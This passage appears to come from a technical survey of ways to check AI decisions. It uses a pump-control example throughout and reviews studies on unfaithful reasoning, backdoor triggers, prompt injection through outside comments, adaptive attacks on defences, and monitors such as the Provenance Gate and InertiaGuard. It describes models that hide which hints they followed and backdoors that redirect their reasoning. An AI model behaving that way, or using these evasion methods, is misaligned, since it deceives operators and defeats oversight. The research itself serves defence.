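Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, added misleading hints to 498 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 12 open-weight models. The six types of hint included a professor's opinion and a leaked answer key. In 10,506 responses, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched both the model's thinking text and the answer shown to the user for words related to the hint.

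| Where the hint's keywords appeared | Share of the 10,506 responses |
|---|---|
| Thinking text and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share of cases with keywords only in the thinking text ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Often the visible answer was just a letter, with no room for an explanation. In other cases it gave a rationale adapted to the hint. For example, DeepSeek-R1's thinking text supported one answer to a medical question, but its visible answer gave a rationale for the hinted one, based on a biological mechanism that had not appeared in its thinking. A record that keeps only the visible explanation would omit the evidence in the thinking text.

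The percentages are approximate because keywords such as "source" and "pattern" can appear for unrelated reasons, and a model can refer to a hint without using any of them. The 10,506 responses also presumably include some where the model would have made the same mistake without the hint.

### When the edit itself is unrealistic

An edit to the rationale may leave the decision unchanged because the model would be unlikely to write that text itself in that context. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) inserted sentences expressing doubts, ethical concerns or alternatives into models' reasoning in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or expose private information. Sentences that were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in another context had little effect on the final decision. The study then had the model continue its own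 reasoning many times and selected continuations with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour entirely.

In the blackmail scenario, about 25% of handwritten insertions had no visible effect on the text around them, compared with 11% of the model's own continuations. Models often ignored the handwritten insertions or soon overrode them. The edits in the driving study came from another language model, a template or a different scene, so they may have the same weakness, and the study may understate how much the rationales matter.

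The choice of edit also affects the result. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) lists four standard edits to a chain of thought: cutting it short, adding a mistake, paraphrasing it and replacing it with filler. For one model on one set of logic questions, the faithfulness score was 0.65 with filler and 0.40 with an added mistake. Nobody can say which score is closer to the truth, because there is no independent record of the model's actual reasoning.

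Edited images have a similar problem. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images with erased lesions. In their main test, it then reported only 9.6% of erased lesions as present, far fewer than the commercial models did. They also tested it on 103 pairs of unedited images, each with one frame showing a polyp and another from the same patient without one. On these pairs, it did no better than the model they started from. A system can learn to pass the probe without improving at the real task, so a probe is more convincing if it also works on natural pairs. For the pump, an engineer could use past readings from the same gauge above and below the limit.

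### Probing one suspect record

Most of these studies measure how a model behaves on average, which may not help an operator determine whether the decision on one suspicious record is wrong. A model with the site-code backdoor would pass any number of probes on pumps from other sites, so the operator has to probe the suspect record itself, or at least one with the same site code.

Even then, a single changed answer proves little if the model's output varies from run to run. Bürger and colleagues point out that an answer can flip by chance after an edit that had no influence on it. Fixing the random seed doesn't solve this, because a small change early in the text can alter what follows. They conclude that such experiments can show how often a fact influences a model's answers, but not whether it influenced a particular answer.

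Smaller expected changes take more runs to detect. With 100 runs before an edit and 100 after, the measured difference can have a standard deviation of up to 7 percentage points from chance alone. With 1,000 of each, this maximum falls to about 2. Detecting a subtle influence like that of the patient's sex therefore takes thousands of runs per patient. The pump's decision should reverse completely when the pressure drops to 5 bar, so a handful of runs at each pressure would probably be enough.

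Choosing what to change can take more computation than the repetition. The thyroid records have 22 details, so testing each one on 500 patients, with 2,000 runs per version, would have taken about 23 million responses. The researchers reduced this by dropping unpromising details early. Testing details one at a time would also miss a backdoor that responds to either of two details, because removing one leaves the other in place. Catching it would require removing both, and 22 details form 231 possible pairs. An operator who doesn't know what the trigger looks like may never change the right part of the input.

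An edit that leaves the trigger in place can help or hinder detection. When the engineer lowers the pump's pressure, the decision does not change because the site code is still in the record. Trap on Text relies on the same effect when it keeps the image. But a paraphrase that leaves the trigger in place produces the same wrong decision each time, and the operator may mistake this consistency for reliability. It is therefore safer to use both edits that should change the decision and edits that should not.

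If the operator suspects one part of the input, a single test of that part may be enough. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies such a test to AI agents that read emails, web pages and other outside material that might contain hidden instructions. Before the agent carries out an action, the software restores the agent's state, removes any text that looks like an instruction from the suspect material, and checks whether the agent still proposes the same action. It keeps the user's request fixed and carries out no actions during the test. In the pump example, the suspect material might be a contractor's note. If the decision changes from "continue" to "stop" after the software cleans the note, the decision depended on the note. The note might still have been legitimate, for instance if it reported that the gauge reads too high.

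Zhang and colleagues saw no successful attacks in tests on three language models. The false alarm rate ranged from 2.1% to 5.2%. If one action in 1,000 were corrupted, only about 2–5% of alarms would be genuine, even if the test caught every attack.

These probes can't detect a false input that the system handles correctly. If the gauge transmits 7.1 bar instead of 9.1, the decision will still respond correctly to every change the engineer makes. Probes can also miss a fault that has since disappeared. If a temporary software error or later tampering turned "stop" into "continue", the system will be working correctly when the engineer tests it, and every probe will give the right response. Getting "stop" from a rerun on the original facts would suggest that this happened.

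## Making the decision a second time and protecting it afterwards

Rerunning the pump's original record is the simplest second decision, but a lasting fault may give the same wrong answer again. An operator can also reword the prompt, use a different model, or remove everything from the input except what came from trusted sources. Which of these would expose the wrong "continue" depends on what caused it:

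| Second decision | Passing bug or later tampering | Site-code backdoor | Misleading comment from an outsider | Gauge sending 7.1 bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model again | Usually | No | Rarely | No |
| Same model, reworded prompt | Usually | No | Sometimes | No |
| Different model | Usually | Usually | Sometimes | No |
| Same model, trusted input only | Usually | No | Usually | No |

None of the four exposes the false gauge reading, because they all start from the same 7.1 bar. Removing untrusted text doesn't expose the backdoor either, since the site code is part of the trusted record.

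### Anchor and Check

*Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) tested a fixed procedure for comparing two or three decisions. The model first answers at a setting where it always picks the most probable next word. This answer, called the *anchor*, is the only one the system may act on.

One or two *checks* then reach an answer in a different way. A check can be the same model with a different prompt, such as one that lists the options in reverse order or requires the equations before the result. It can also be a model of similar size from another developer.

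Finally, a short program with no language model in it compares one field that the developers chose in advance, such as the decision, and ignores all other text. With one check, there are five possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Anchor | Check | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Continue | Continue | Acts |
| Disagree | Continue | Stop | Holds for review |
| Fallback to the anchor | Continue | Unreadable | Holds for review |
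| Fallback to the check | Unreadable | Stop | Holds for review |
| Invalid | Unreadable | Unreadable | Holds for review |

With two checks, all three answers have to match before the system acts.

Chejarla ran eight open-weight models on 6,000 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and science. The anchors were wrong 23.6% of the time. The usual alternative is to draw 5 or 10 samples from one model at a more random setting and measure how much they agree. In the table, each method acts only when all its answers match, and any mismatch counts as an alarm. The false alarm rates follow from Chejarla's other figures.

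| Method | Cost per 1,000 questions | Acted on | Wrong among those | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor and a random sample of the same model | $0.14 | 84.0% | 13.6% | 52% | 5% |
| Anchor and another model | $0.14 | 76.2% | 7.7% | 75% | 8% |
| Anchor, reworded prompt and another model | $0.21 | 70.1% | 5.4% | 84% | 13% |
| 5 samples of one model | $0.35 | 72.5% | 7.9% | 75% | 13% |
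| 10 samples of one model | $0.71 | 67.6% | 6.3% | 81% | 18% |
| 5 samples split between two models | $0.35 | 66.1% | 4.3% | 87% | 19% |

Three answers from different routes caught more errors than ten samples of one model, at under a third of the cost and with fewer false alarms. The advantage comes mostly from using a second model. Sampling from two models caught slightly more errors than the three answers did, but it cost more and held back more correct answers.

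The sampling methods gain a little accuracy because they can return the most common answer. Taking ten samples from one model gave the right answer 77.5% of the time, and splitting ten samples between two models gave it 79.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the anchor. Chejarla's procedure gives up this gain so that the answer can't change with the sampling.

A random sample from the same model was a poor check because it repeated a wrong anchor 41–77% of the time, depending on the question set. The reworded prompt repeated it 27–55% of the time, and the other model 19–44%.

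For an error introduced after the model has answered, the ranking could well reverse. When the anchor was right, a new sample of the same model matched it 83–98% of the time, and another model matched it 67–97% of the time. If someone changed a correct "stop" to "continue" in the stored record, the original model would therefore be the more reliable witness, with fewer false alarms on untouched records. (Chejarla did not tamper with any answers.)

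A disagreement doesn't show which answer is wrong. Even when both checks gave the same answer and the anchor gave another, the anchor was right 21% of the time, so software that always used the checks' answer would have replaced some correct answers.

The quality of the second model also matters, since a much weaker one added little. GLM 5, the most accurate model in the study, benefited least because every available checker was weaker.

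Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, combined reworded prompts with several models to find false statements in longer answers. When they drew every sample from a single model instead, the detection rate for whole responses fell from 53.2% to 51.8%, and the share of alarms that were genuine fell from 83.8% to 77.2%. Increasing the number of samples from 5 to 20 didn't consistently improve either result.

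### When both decisions are wrong

The three-answer version of Anchor and Check still acted on 16% of the wrong answers, because all three routes had led to the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied this problem with true and false claims. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two models accept, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is

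p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose one model accepts 5% of false claims and a second accepts 10%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims pass both models, and comparing their decisions exposes 90% of the first model's errors. If the second model makes every error the first one makes, 5% of false claims pass both, and the comparison exposes none of the first model's errors.

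Real pairs of models fell between these extremes. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal state. On average, disagreement between the two models in a pair exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors.

Choosing models from different families helped surprisingly little. It lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. These results are compatible with Chejarla's, which compared another model with a new sample of the same model, while Gorbett and colleagues always compared two different models.

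Other studies have found the same pattern in models' written answers:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option more often than chance would predict. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and also between more accurate models.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, fewer than the best single model (90.5%), even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.
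- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that nine judge models carried as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, while independent errors would have produced such a result on fewer than one item in the whole test.

Adding more models therefore gives less protection than you would expect from the number of votes, and the models' remaining errors may become more alike as the models improve.

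A model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 samples per question from several OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples on 77% of the difficult four-option science questions, and that answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were hard, so the error rate on everyday decisions would probably be much lower.

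Running the same model again also doesn't help against the site-code backdoor, because the trigger is still in the record. A different model normally wouldn't have the backdoor, but it might if both models had learned from the same corrupted data. Consistent answers can mislead even without an attack, as when the medical models gave stable answers while ignoring the image.

Asking the question in opposite forms can expose some shared errors. If two models both accept "the pump may keep running" and "the pump must stop", each has contradicted itself, which a checker can detect without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with pairs of claims of which exactly one was true. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the method exposed 30–78% of the errors that two models' direct answers shared, depending on the dataset. It missed cases in which both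 models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

### Decision models

TypeSafe released Jev, the decision model in the *DICE* study, in early access in September 2026. An application sends Jev a description of a case and one or more questions. For each question, Jev returns a choice from named options, a rating of the case on a scale, or the probability that the answer is yes. OpenAI's Decisions API works similarly and also accepts images.

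The application's code then acts on the answer. In a customer-support example from AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, and ordinary code checks whether the customer is eligible and applies the refund limit. For the pump, Jev might give a probability of 0.93 that operation must stop, and the controller might stop the pump if the probability is above 0.5.

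Decision models give no rationale to compare with the decision, so an operator can only check the answer against the input, probe the model, or make the decision again. Jev evaluates the questions in a request separately, so the operator could ask both whether the pump must stop and whether it may continue, with little overhead. This would catch contradictory answers, but not wrong answers that are consistent with each other.

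### The Provenance Gate

A decision model often reads comments from outsiders, such as replies to a support ticket. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) showed that comments containing no new facts can change the model's decision. If the original decision was right, the changed one must be wrong, because the facts and the rule are the same.

In the study's tests, added comments changed 75 of 216 correct Jev decisions (34.7%). In 65 of those cases, an independent check by another model confirmed that the comments added no facts and broke none of the study's other rules.

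Making the decision again with the comments still in place doesn't help much. In 72 of the 75 cases, Jev repeated the changed decision in all five further queries. In *Nudge the Judge*, Luo, Ji and colleagues (2026) tried a majority vote of three Jev judgments in ten real applications. The vote reduced the share of decisions changed by manipulated outside text only from 78.7% to 77.6%.

Wang and colleagues therefore proposed the *Provenance Gate*, which selects the input by its source. It divides the input into the original record, entries from authorised sources, and entries from everyone else. It then works in four steps:

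1. The application gets a decision on the original record.
2. When entries arrive, it gets a decision on the record with all the entries.
3. The gate gets a *trusted decision* on the record with only the authorised entries.
4. The gate returns the trusted decision. If the decision from step 2 is different, the gate holds the change and reports it.

An application would make the first two queries anyway. The gate needs one extra query only if there are authorised entries, because without them the trusted decision is the same as the first one.

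Making the trusted decision only when the entries change the result would miss some attacks. Suppose the pump's record shows 7.5 bar and the first decision is "continue". An authorised engineer then enters a new reading of 9.1 bar, which should change the decision to "stop", but an outsider's comment causes the model to keep it at "continue". The decisions before and after the entries are identical, so this rule would skip the trusted decision, the only one that would show that the pump should stop.

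Authorised entries can cause a different problem if they change the rule instead of the facts. For example, an engineer might write that the pressure limit is only advisory. The gate's query for the trusted decision therefore also includes a question about whether any entry changes or reinterprets the rule. The gate accepts a changed decision only if the probability of "no" is at least 0.5, and otherwise refers the case to a person. It also refers cases where the model's answer lies exactly between two decisions.

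### The guarantee and what it leaves out

Wang and colleagues prove that the gate's output depends on the record, the authorised entries and the question, but not on the unauthorised entries. This follows because the output depends only on the decision on the original record, the trusted decision and the answer about rule changes, and the model produces all three without seeing any unauthorised text. Outsiders can influence the decision from step 2, but that decision affects only whether the gate reports an attempt.

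The proposition assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input, and that only the application can label the source of each entry and does so correctly.

Jev meets the first assumption only approximately, since repeating an identical query changed 1.4% of its correct decisions. The second may be harder to meet in practice, because the gate treats an outsider's comment as trusted if someone pastes it into the main record without a label. It also treats an authorised source as trusted after an attacker has taken it over.

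The guarantee doesn't make the decision correct. If the model misjudges the trusted record, the gate returns that mistake, and it would also return a decision altered by a backdoor that responds to the site code. The gate also holds back changes prompted by helpful comments. If a contractor without authorised status points out that the gauge reads too high, the comment has no effect until an authorised person enters it.

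AgentSentry, described earlier, also repeats a decision after cleaning the outside material, but it has to detect which text looks like an instruction. The Provenance Gate doesn't classify the outsiders' text at all, so rewording a comment can't get it through.

### Replaying attacks and adapting them

To test a defence, researchers can rerun attacks that worked on the undefended system (a *replay test*) or let the attack adjust to the defence (an *adaptive test*). A replay test can make a defence look much stronger than it is, because nobody designed the recorded attacks to get past it.

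Wang and colleagues compared the gate with six other defences. The replay test used all 75 successful attacks on Jev, and the adaptive test used a subset of about 60 questions.

| Defence | Recorded attacks blocked | Fall in successful attacks after adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model that comments are unverified opinions | 55% | 30% |
| Putting markers around the comments | 57% | 30% |
| Replacing the spaces in comments with a marker | 49% | 24% |
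| Repeating the task after the comments | 41% | 38% |
| Sending low-confidence answers to a person | 64% | 38% |
| Discarding comments that appear to reinterpret the rule | 65% | 62% |
| Provenance Gate | 100% | Not tested |

Most of the defences that depend on how the model reads the comments lost about half their effect when the attack could adapt. The differences between them are unreliable, because each figure for an adaptive attack comes from a single run that started with around 20 successful attacks. The confidence defence also places a heavy burden on honest users, since it referred 26% of correct decisions to a person when there were no comments.

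The gate's 100% result in the replay test follows almost directly from its design. The researchers attacked only questions that Jev had answered correctly, and the gate returns that earlier answer when there are no authorised entries. It held the change in 74 cases and referred the other to a person. The researchers considered an adaptive test unnecessary because the proof already rules out any influence from the comments. That is reasonable if the assumptions hold, but a real deployment would still need to test whether its source labels are correct.

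The gate must also let legitimate changes through. On 18 small records with one authorised change each, it held none of the changes when it used Jev. When it used the smallest model tested, which has 0.8 billion parameters, it wrongly held or referred 45.5% of them.

### Corruption between the model and the software

A second decision can be right and still have no effect if the surrounding software uses it wrongly. The *DICE* study by Dong and colleagues, whose altered expiry dates were described earlier, also tested two faults of this kind.

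In the first, they reversed the question. Jev was asked whether to withhold permission instead of whether to grant it, but the program still treated "yes" as approval. Jev answered 11 of the 12 reversed questions correctly, and each correct answer led to a wrong approval. A second model would probably answer "yes" too, so comparing the two answers would not reveal the reversal.

A model-based check of whether the question still contained the right policy conditions let all 11 wrong approvals through, because the reversed questions still contained those conditions. It also rejected 2 of 12 sound questions. An explicit check that "yes" still meant approval stopped every wrong approval and accepted all 12 sound questions. However, the model-based check did reject the reversed questions in a separate set of 36 cases with different wording, so its failure may depend on the phrasing.

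In the second fault, the software reused an old answer. In 12 cases, a person was eligible for permission until an update to the record made them ineligible. The software used Jev's genuine answer from before the update and granted permission every time.

Checking that the answer came from Jev and was unaltered didn't stop any of these approvals, because both were true. An auditor who saw only the old question and answer also accepted all 12. A check that tied each answer to the current request rejected all 12 old answers and accepted all 12 current ones.

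For the altered expiry dates, the researchers compared the extracted facts with the source document. This stopped all six wrong approvals but also rejected 3 of 36 faithful extractions. All these studies were small, and each check targeted a fault its designers already knew about.

A simpler fault occurs when software misreads a sound answer. Suppose Jev returns a 0.93 probability that the pump must stop, but the program reads it as the probability that the pump may continue. A log of only the final decision would show an ordinary "continue". To find the error, an auditor needs the original response, the value the program used, and the rule that converts the response into that value.

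The two faults that Dong and colleagues tested can occur even when the value Jev returned matches the value the program read. With the reversed question, Jev returned "yes" and the program read it correctly. With the old answer, the program also read the response correctly, but the response belonged to an earlier request. The log therefore has to include the exact question, what each answer means for the action, and the version of the record that Jev received. It must also be inaccessible to anyone who could alter the decision, as the researchers assumed in their tests.

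Chejarla recommends storing every raw answer with its model, prompt, settings and time, and the version of the comparison rule. Anyone can then rerun the comparison and get the same outcome. They may not get the same answers if they query the model again. On the commercial service Chejarla used, 7.7% of anchors changed when the same model received the same prompt again at its most predictable setting.

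### Paired runs of the whole application

Logs record what happened in one run but may not be enough to tell whether outside text caused the decision. To test this, engineers can run the whole application twice with the same settings and starting state, changing only the outside text, and compare what it does.

Luo and colleagues built a tool that does this and applied it to 228 open-source applications that use Jev. The tool follows each answer through the application's code to the decision the program acts on. This matters because a harmless-looking change in the model's answer can cross a threshold in the code. In one trading program, Jev judged market news negative both times, so comparing only the labels would have shown no difference. But Jev's confidence fell from 0.70 to 0.16. The program ignored any judgment with confidence below 0.5, so it discarded the warning in the second run.

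Manipulated outside text changed the program's decision in 81.5% of 2,273 test cases. The researchers chose applications in which outside text could reach Jev and refined the manipulated text over several attempts, so this is not a failure rate for normal use.

A changed decision isn't always wrong, since outside text may contain facts that ought to matter. Luo and colleagues therefore count a change as a confirmed attack only if the first decision matched an independently established answer and the second did not. Such an answer may not exist when an application is in everyday use, but engineers can still run the application on past cases with known outcomes.

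## Confidence scores and signals from inside the model

Before a model returns "continue operation", it computes a probability for that answer and for each alternative. It derives these probabilities from its *activations*, the numbers it calculates at each layer as it processes the input. The probabilities or the activations might reveal a problem with a decision whose text looks normal, but many operators can see only the text.

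| What can be read | Example for the pump | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Continue operation" | Every user |
| Option probabilities | Continue 0.93, stop 0.07 | Users of services that return them, and anyone running the model themselves |
| Activations | Thousands of numbers per layer for each word | The developer, and anyone running a model with published weights |

Decision models such as Jev return a probability for every option. With other models, access to these probabilities can depend on the interface. In *JevBreak*, Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-6-luna through the company's Decisions API and through a chat interface that returned no probabilities. To estimate them in chat, they asked each question nine times and counted the answers. A confidence of at least 0.85 requires at least eight of the nine answers to match.

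The spread over the alternatives matters when there are several options. If the top option has a probability of 0.5, the other half might all be on one rival or divided among ten. *Entropy* measures this spread. It is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely:

entropy = −(sum over all options of p × ln p)

With only "stop" and "continue", the top probability already determines the spread.

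Stored probabilities help detect when a program misreads the model's answer or someone changes it afterwards. Software can flag any record whose decision isn't the most probable option, as long as the fault hasn't altered the probabilities too. It's much harder to detect a failure in which the model itself gives the wrong option a high probability.

### Confidence thresholds under manipulation

Many operators let software act on a decision when its probability is above a threshold and send the rest to a person. Birur and colleagues tested a threshold of 0.85 on seven decision models, using 240 records from 16 tasks such as routing complaints and classifying contract clauses. They added text to one field of the evidence, left everything else unchanged, and tried to get each wrong answer in turn.

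The table's third column covers only records that the model originally judged correctly. The last column covers decisions with a confidence of at least 0.85 and gives the share that the added text changed to wrong answers whose confidence was also at least 0.85.

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Chosen wrong answer obtained | Wrong answer passed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 99.2% | 31.6% | 0.3–4.9% |
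| Jev 1.13 | 98.3% | 36.6% | 0.3–4.9% |
| strands-2B | 90.4% | 57.3% | 0.3–4.9% |
| clef | 95.4% | 69.1% | 0.3–4.9% |
| decider-4b | 90.8% | 78.9% | About 20% |
| gpt-6-luna | 95.0% | 88.2% | About 20% |
| GLiNER2.5 | 65.0% | 99.4% | Nearly 90% |

The threshold worked fairly well for the first four models, because most of their manipulated answers had a confidence below 0.85. It was nearly useless for GLiNER2.5, which typically gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.99.

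The low figures may be too reassuring, because the researchers stopped once the model returned the wrong answer and didn't try to raise its confidence in that answer. Someone who knew the threshold could keep going until the model's confidence passed it.

Accuracy was a poor guide to which models were vulnerable. Clef and gpt-6-luna were almost equally accurate on unaltered records, but the added text succeeded 69% of the time with clef and 88% with gpt-6-luna. High confidence in the original answer didn't always protect a model either. For Jev, the success rate fell from 62% on the closest decisions to 21% on the clearest ones, but for gpt-6-luna it was between 84% and 92% at every level of confidence.

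Even when the added text failed to produce the chosen wrong answer, it lowered confidence below 0.85 for 66–91% of the previously confident decisions, depending on the model. The threshold would send all of these to a person, so an outsider who can't change the decisions could still overload the reviewers.

### InertiaGuard

A threshold uses only the final probabilities, but when a model reasons before answering, an operator can also track how the probabilities change during the reasoning. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced InertiaGuard, which looks for a sudden redirection to detect backdoors in models that answer questions about images. In these attacks, the reasoning begins correctly and then turns towards a wrong answer, often in words that resemble ordinary self-correction.

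InertiaGuard needs the image, the question, the written reasoning and the model's probabilities for each next word. The operator must also be able to run the model again on altered inputs. The method has five steps:

1. At the end of each sentence, it adds a phrase asking for the final answer and reads the probability of each option. It also takes a reading before the reasoning starts and another at the final answer.
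2. For every stretch of text between two readings, it measures how far the option probabilities moved.
3. It adds up the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities over the same stretch. The total is low if the model was nearly certain of every word.
4. It keeps only stretches with at least one word that depends strongly on the image. To find these words, it replaces the image with a black frame and checks how much the next-word probabilities change.
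5. It scores each remaining stretch and gives the whole response its lowest score.

The score, which the researchers call *belief inertia*, is

score = total next-word entropy − change in the option probabilities.

The change is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the sum over all options of p(after) × ln(p(after) / p(before)).

Suppose the pump model reads a photograph of the gauge, and one sentence moves it from 98% "stop" to 98% "continue", a change of about 3.7. If the model was nearly certain of every word in that sentence, the total entropy might be 0.5, and subtracting the change gives a score of −3.2. An honest reconsideration, in which the model could have chosen different words at many points, might have a total entropy of 12 and a score of 8.3.

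A low score is suspicious because a predictable sentence shouldn't cause a large surprise. If the sentence had a 90% chance of coming next and leads to 98% "continue", the reading before it should already have given "continue" at least 0.9 × 0.98, or 88%. Zhang and colleagues prove that the score can't be negative if the readings are consistent in this way and the model always picks its most probable next word. Real readings aren't fully consistent, so the method sets its threshold from 50 responses by the same model to normal inputs for the same task. It flags responses that score below the 5th percentile of these.

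The main tests used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with four backdoors and 200 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets. Two of the datasets also supplied training data for the backdoors. The table compares average detection rates, at a false alarm rate of about 5%, for InertiaGuard and two models that read the reasoning and judged whether it was suspicious.

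| Check | Datasets used in training the backdoors | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| InertiaGuard | 97% | 90% |
| GLM-4.5V, given the image, question and reasoning | 91% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-120b, given the question and reasoning | 56% | 10% |

Detection rates were also above 90% on four other models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The check added 0.8 seconds to responses that took 4.9 seconds on average. When Zhang and colleagues trained a backdoor to change the answer gradually instead of in one turn, the detection rate fell to 78%.

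If one response in 1,000 were corrupted, only about 2% of alarms would be genuine, even at the 97% detection rate. Fifty normal responses are too few to set a threshold that gives a much lower false alarm rate.

### When only the last step changes

Zhang and colleagues didn't test InertiaGuard on a backdoor that leaves the reasoning sound and changes only the answer. It might catch one, because it takes a reading at the final answer. If "stop" is the more probable answer after the last sentence and the model then answers "continue", the probabilities have reversed with almost no text in between. However, the method would ignore that short stretch of text unless it contained a word that depends on the image.

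A more serious difficulty is that the phrase used to elicit the final answer may itself set off the backdoor, since the trigger is still in the input. Every reading would then favour "continue", including those taken before the reasoning starts, so there would be no redirection to detect.

The attack in the tests closest to a decision-only failure was a backdoor that makes the model give the right answer and then replace it in a short final statement. InertiaGuard caught between 87% and almost 100% of these responses, depending on the dataset. But the replacement was visible in the text, and a decision-only failure may not include such a statement.

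InertiaGuard also doesn't help if software changes the decision after the model has answered, because the model's probabilities will look normal. Comparing the stored decision with the model's most probable option works better in that case.

### Explanations and layers in backdoored models

Activations show more directly how an answer forms. In an early study of this, *When Backdoors Speak*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) trained backdoors into Llama 3 8B, mostly on the task of classifying film reviews and tweets by sentiment. After the model chose a label, they had it complete a sentence explaining why.

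The explanations were worse when the trigger was present. For film reviews with a single-word trigger, GPT-4o's average rating of the explanations fell from 4.1 to 1.9 out of 5 for coherence and from 4.5 to 2.0 for relevance. About 17% of the explanations for triggered inputs named the trigger as the reason for the label. Others were more plausible. When the model labelled a review calling a film "unflinchingly bleak and desperate" as positive, one explanation was that the tone suggested an impactful, thought-provoking film.

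Ge and colleagues also translated the activations at each layer into the word the model would output if it stopped there. The label appeared well before the final layer for normal reviews, but only in the last few layers for triggered ones. Their numerical measure multiplies each layer's number by the top word's probability, so it can't fully distinguish a label that appears late from one that is less certain.

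GPT-4o distinguished triggered inputs from normal ones with 97.5% accuracy using only the explanations, and a simple classifier did so with 98.8% accuracy using the top word's probability at each layer.

The explanation result is much less useful for detecting a decision-only failure. The model had to justify a label that usually contradicted the review, and it did this badly. In a decision-only failure, it may write a normal rationale before anything goes wrong. The layer readings could still help because they don't depend on the rationale's quality, but they come from short sentiment tasks with no reasoning before the label, so the same pattern may not appear at the end of a long chain of thought.

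Activations can also help an operator decide whether to trust a model at all. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test that ranked the trigger group well above chance in all eight backdoored models examined. The test evaluates the model as a whole and doesn't identify which past decisions were wrong.

### Comparing activations with the stated decision

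To check a single record, an operator can train a small classifier to read an answer from the model's activations, then compare that answer with the decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a simple way to build such a classifier. Researchers average the activations from cases where the model eventually answered "yes", do the same for "no", and subtract one average from the other. They then take a new case's activations before the model has written any reasoning and measure how closely they align with this difference.

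In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) measured how much such a classifier adds to the output probabilities. They gave a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 conclusions and asked whether each followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. But when a valid conclusion was paired with an invalid one, the model gave "yes" a higher probability for the valid one in 89% of pairs. A classifier reading the activations ranked 96% of pairs correctly.

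Most of the missing information was therefore already in the probabilities. Moving the cut-off for "yes", without using the activations, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the eight-billion-parameter version, the two rankings were almost equal, at 98.0% and 98.9%. For tasks like these, an operator who has the option probabilities and sets the cut-off using past cases with known answers may gain little from the activations. When the model couldn't solve a problem, such as following a long path through a grid, neither signal was much better than guessing.

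Activations had a larger advantage in *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), which tested decision models on cases where a log conflicts with the current state. In the pump example, the log might record that an operator has reduced the pressure while the gauge still shows 9.1 bar. In 53–100% of cases where a step had failed but was logged as successful, the models acted as if it had worked.

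Three open models scored whether a step had succeeded, based on descriptions of phone screens. In pairs where the log claimed success, the models' own scores ranked a successful step above a failed one only 51–61% of the time, compared with 74–79% for classifiers that used the models' activations. In one of these models, information from the current screen had most of its effect by the middle layers, while the log's claim gained influence mainly in the last few layers.

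Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used this in EviGate, which reads a middle layer of the model and blocks a decision such as "finished" or "buy" if the previous step appears to have failed. On the phone tests with decider-4b, 38% of failed steps got through, compared with 72% using a threshold on the model's own score. The published accuracy implies that EviGate also blocked about 20% of successful steps.

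The classifier needs training examples from the system it will monitor. In a simulated shop where 30% of option clicks silently failed, EviGate raised an agent's success rate from 8.5% to 13.5% when trained on that agent's own records. When trained instead on cases constructed for the offline tests, it blocked 95% of purchases, and success fell to 2.5%. The researchers couldn't apply it to Jev because TypeSafe doesn't give customers access to the model's activations.

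Other classifiers read activations to find hidden instructions in the input. On unfamiliar datasets, the classifier in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) detected 68% of instructions planted in outside material, while a language-model judge detected 46% at the same 3.5% false alarm rate. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) found that a similar classifier's detection rate fell by about half against an attacker who knew how it worked.

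An answer read from activations isn't necessarily the model's decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) studied puzzles that Qwen3.5-4B solved correctly after considering several candidates. Just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, a classifier could identify that candidate 97% of the time. A classifier trained to read the final answer at the same point was right only 22% of the time, close to chance. A check that treated the upcoming candidate as the model's decision would raise false alarms on these correct responses.

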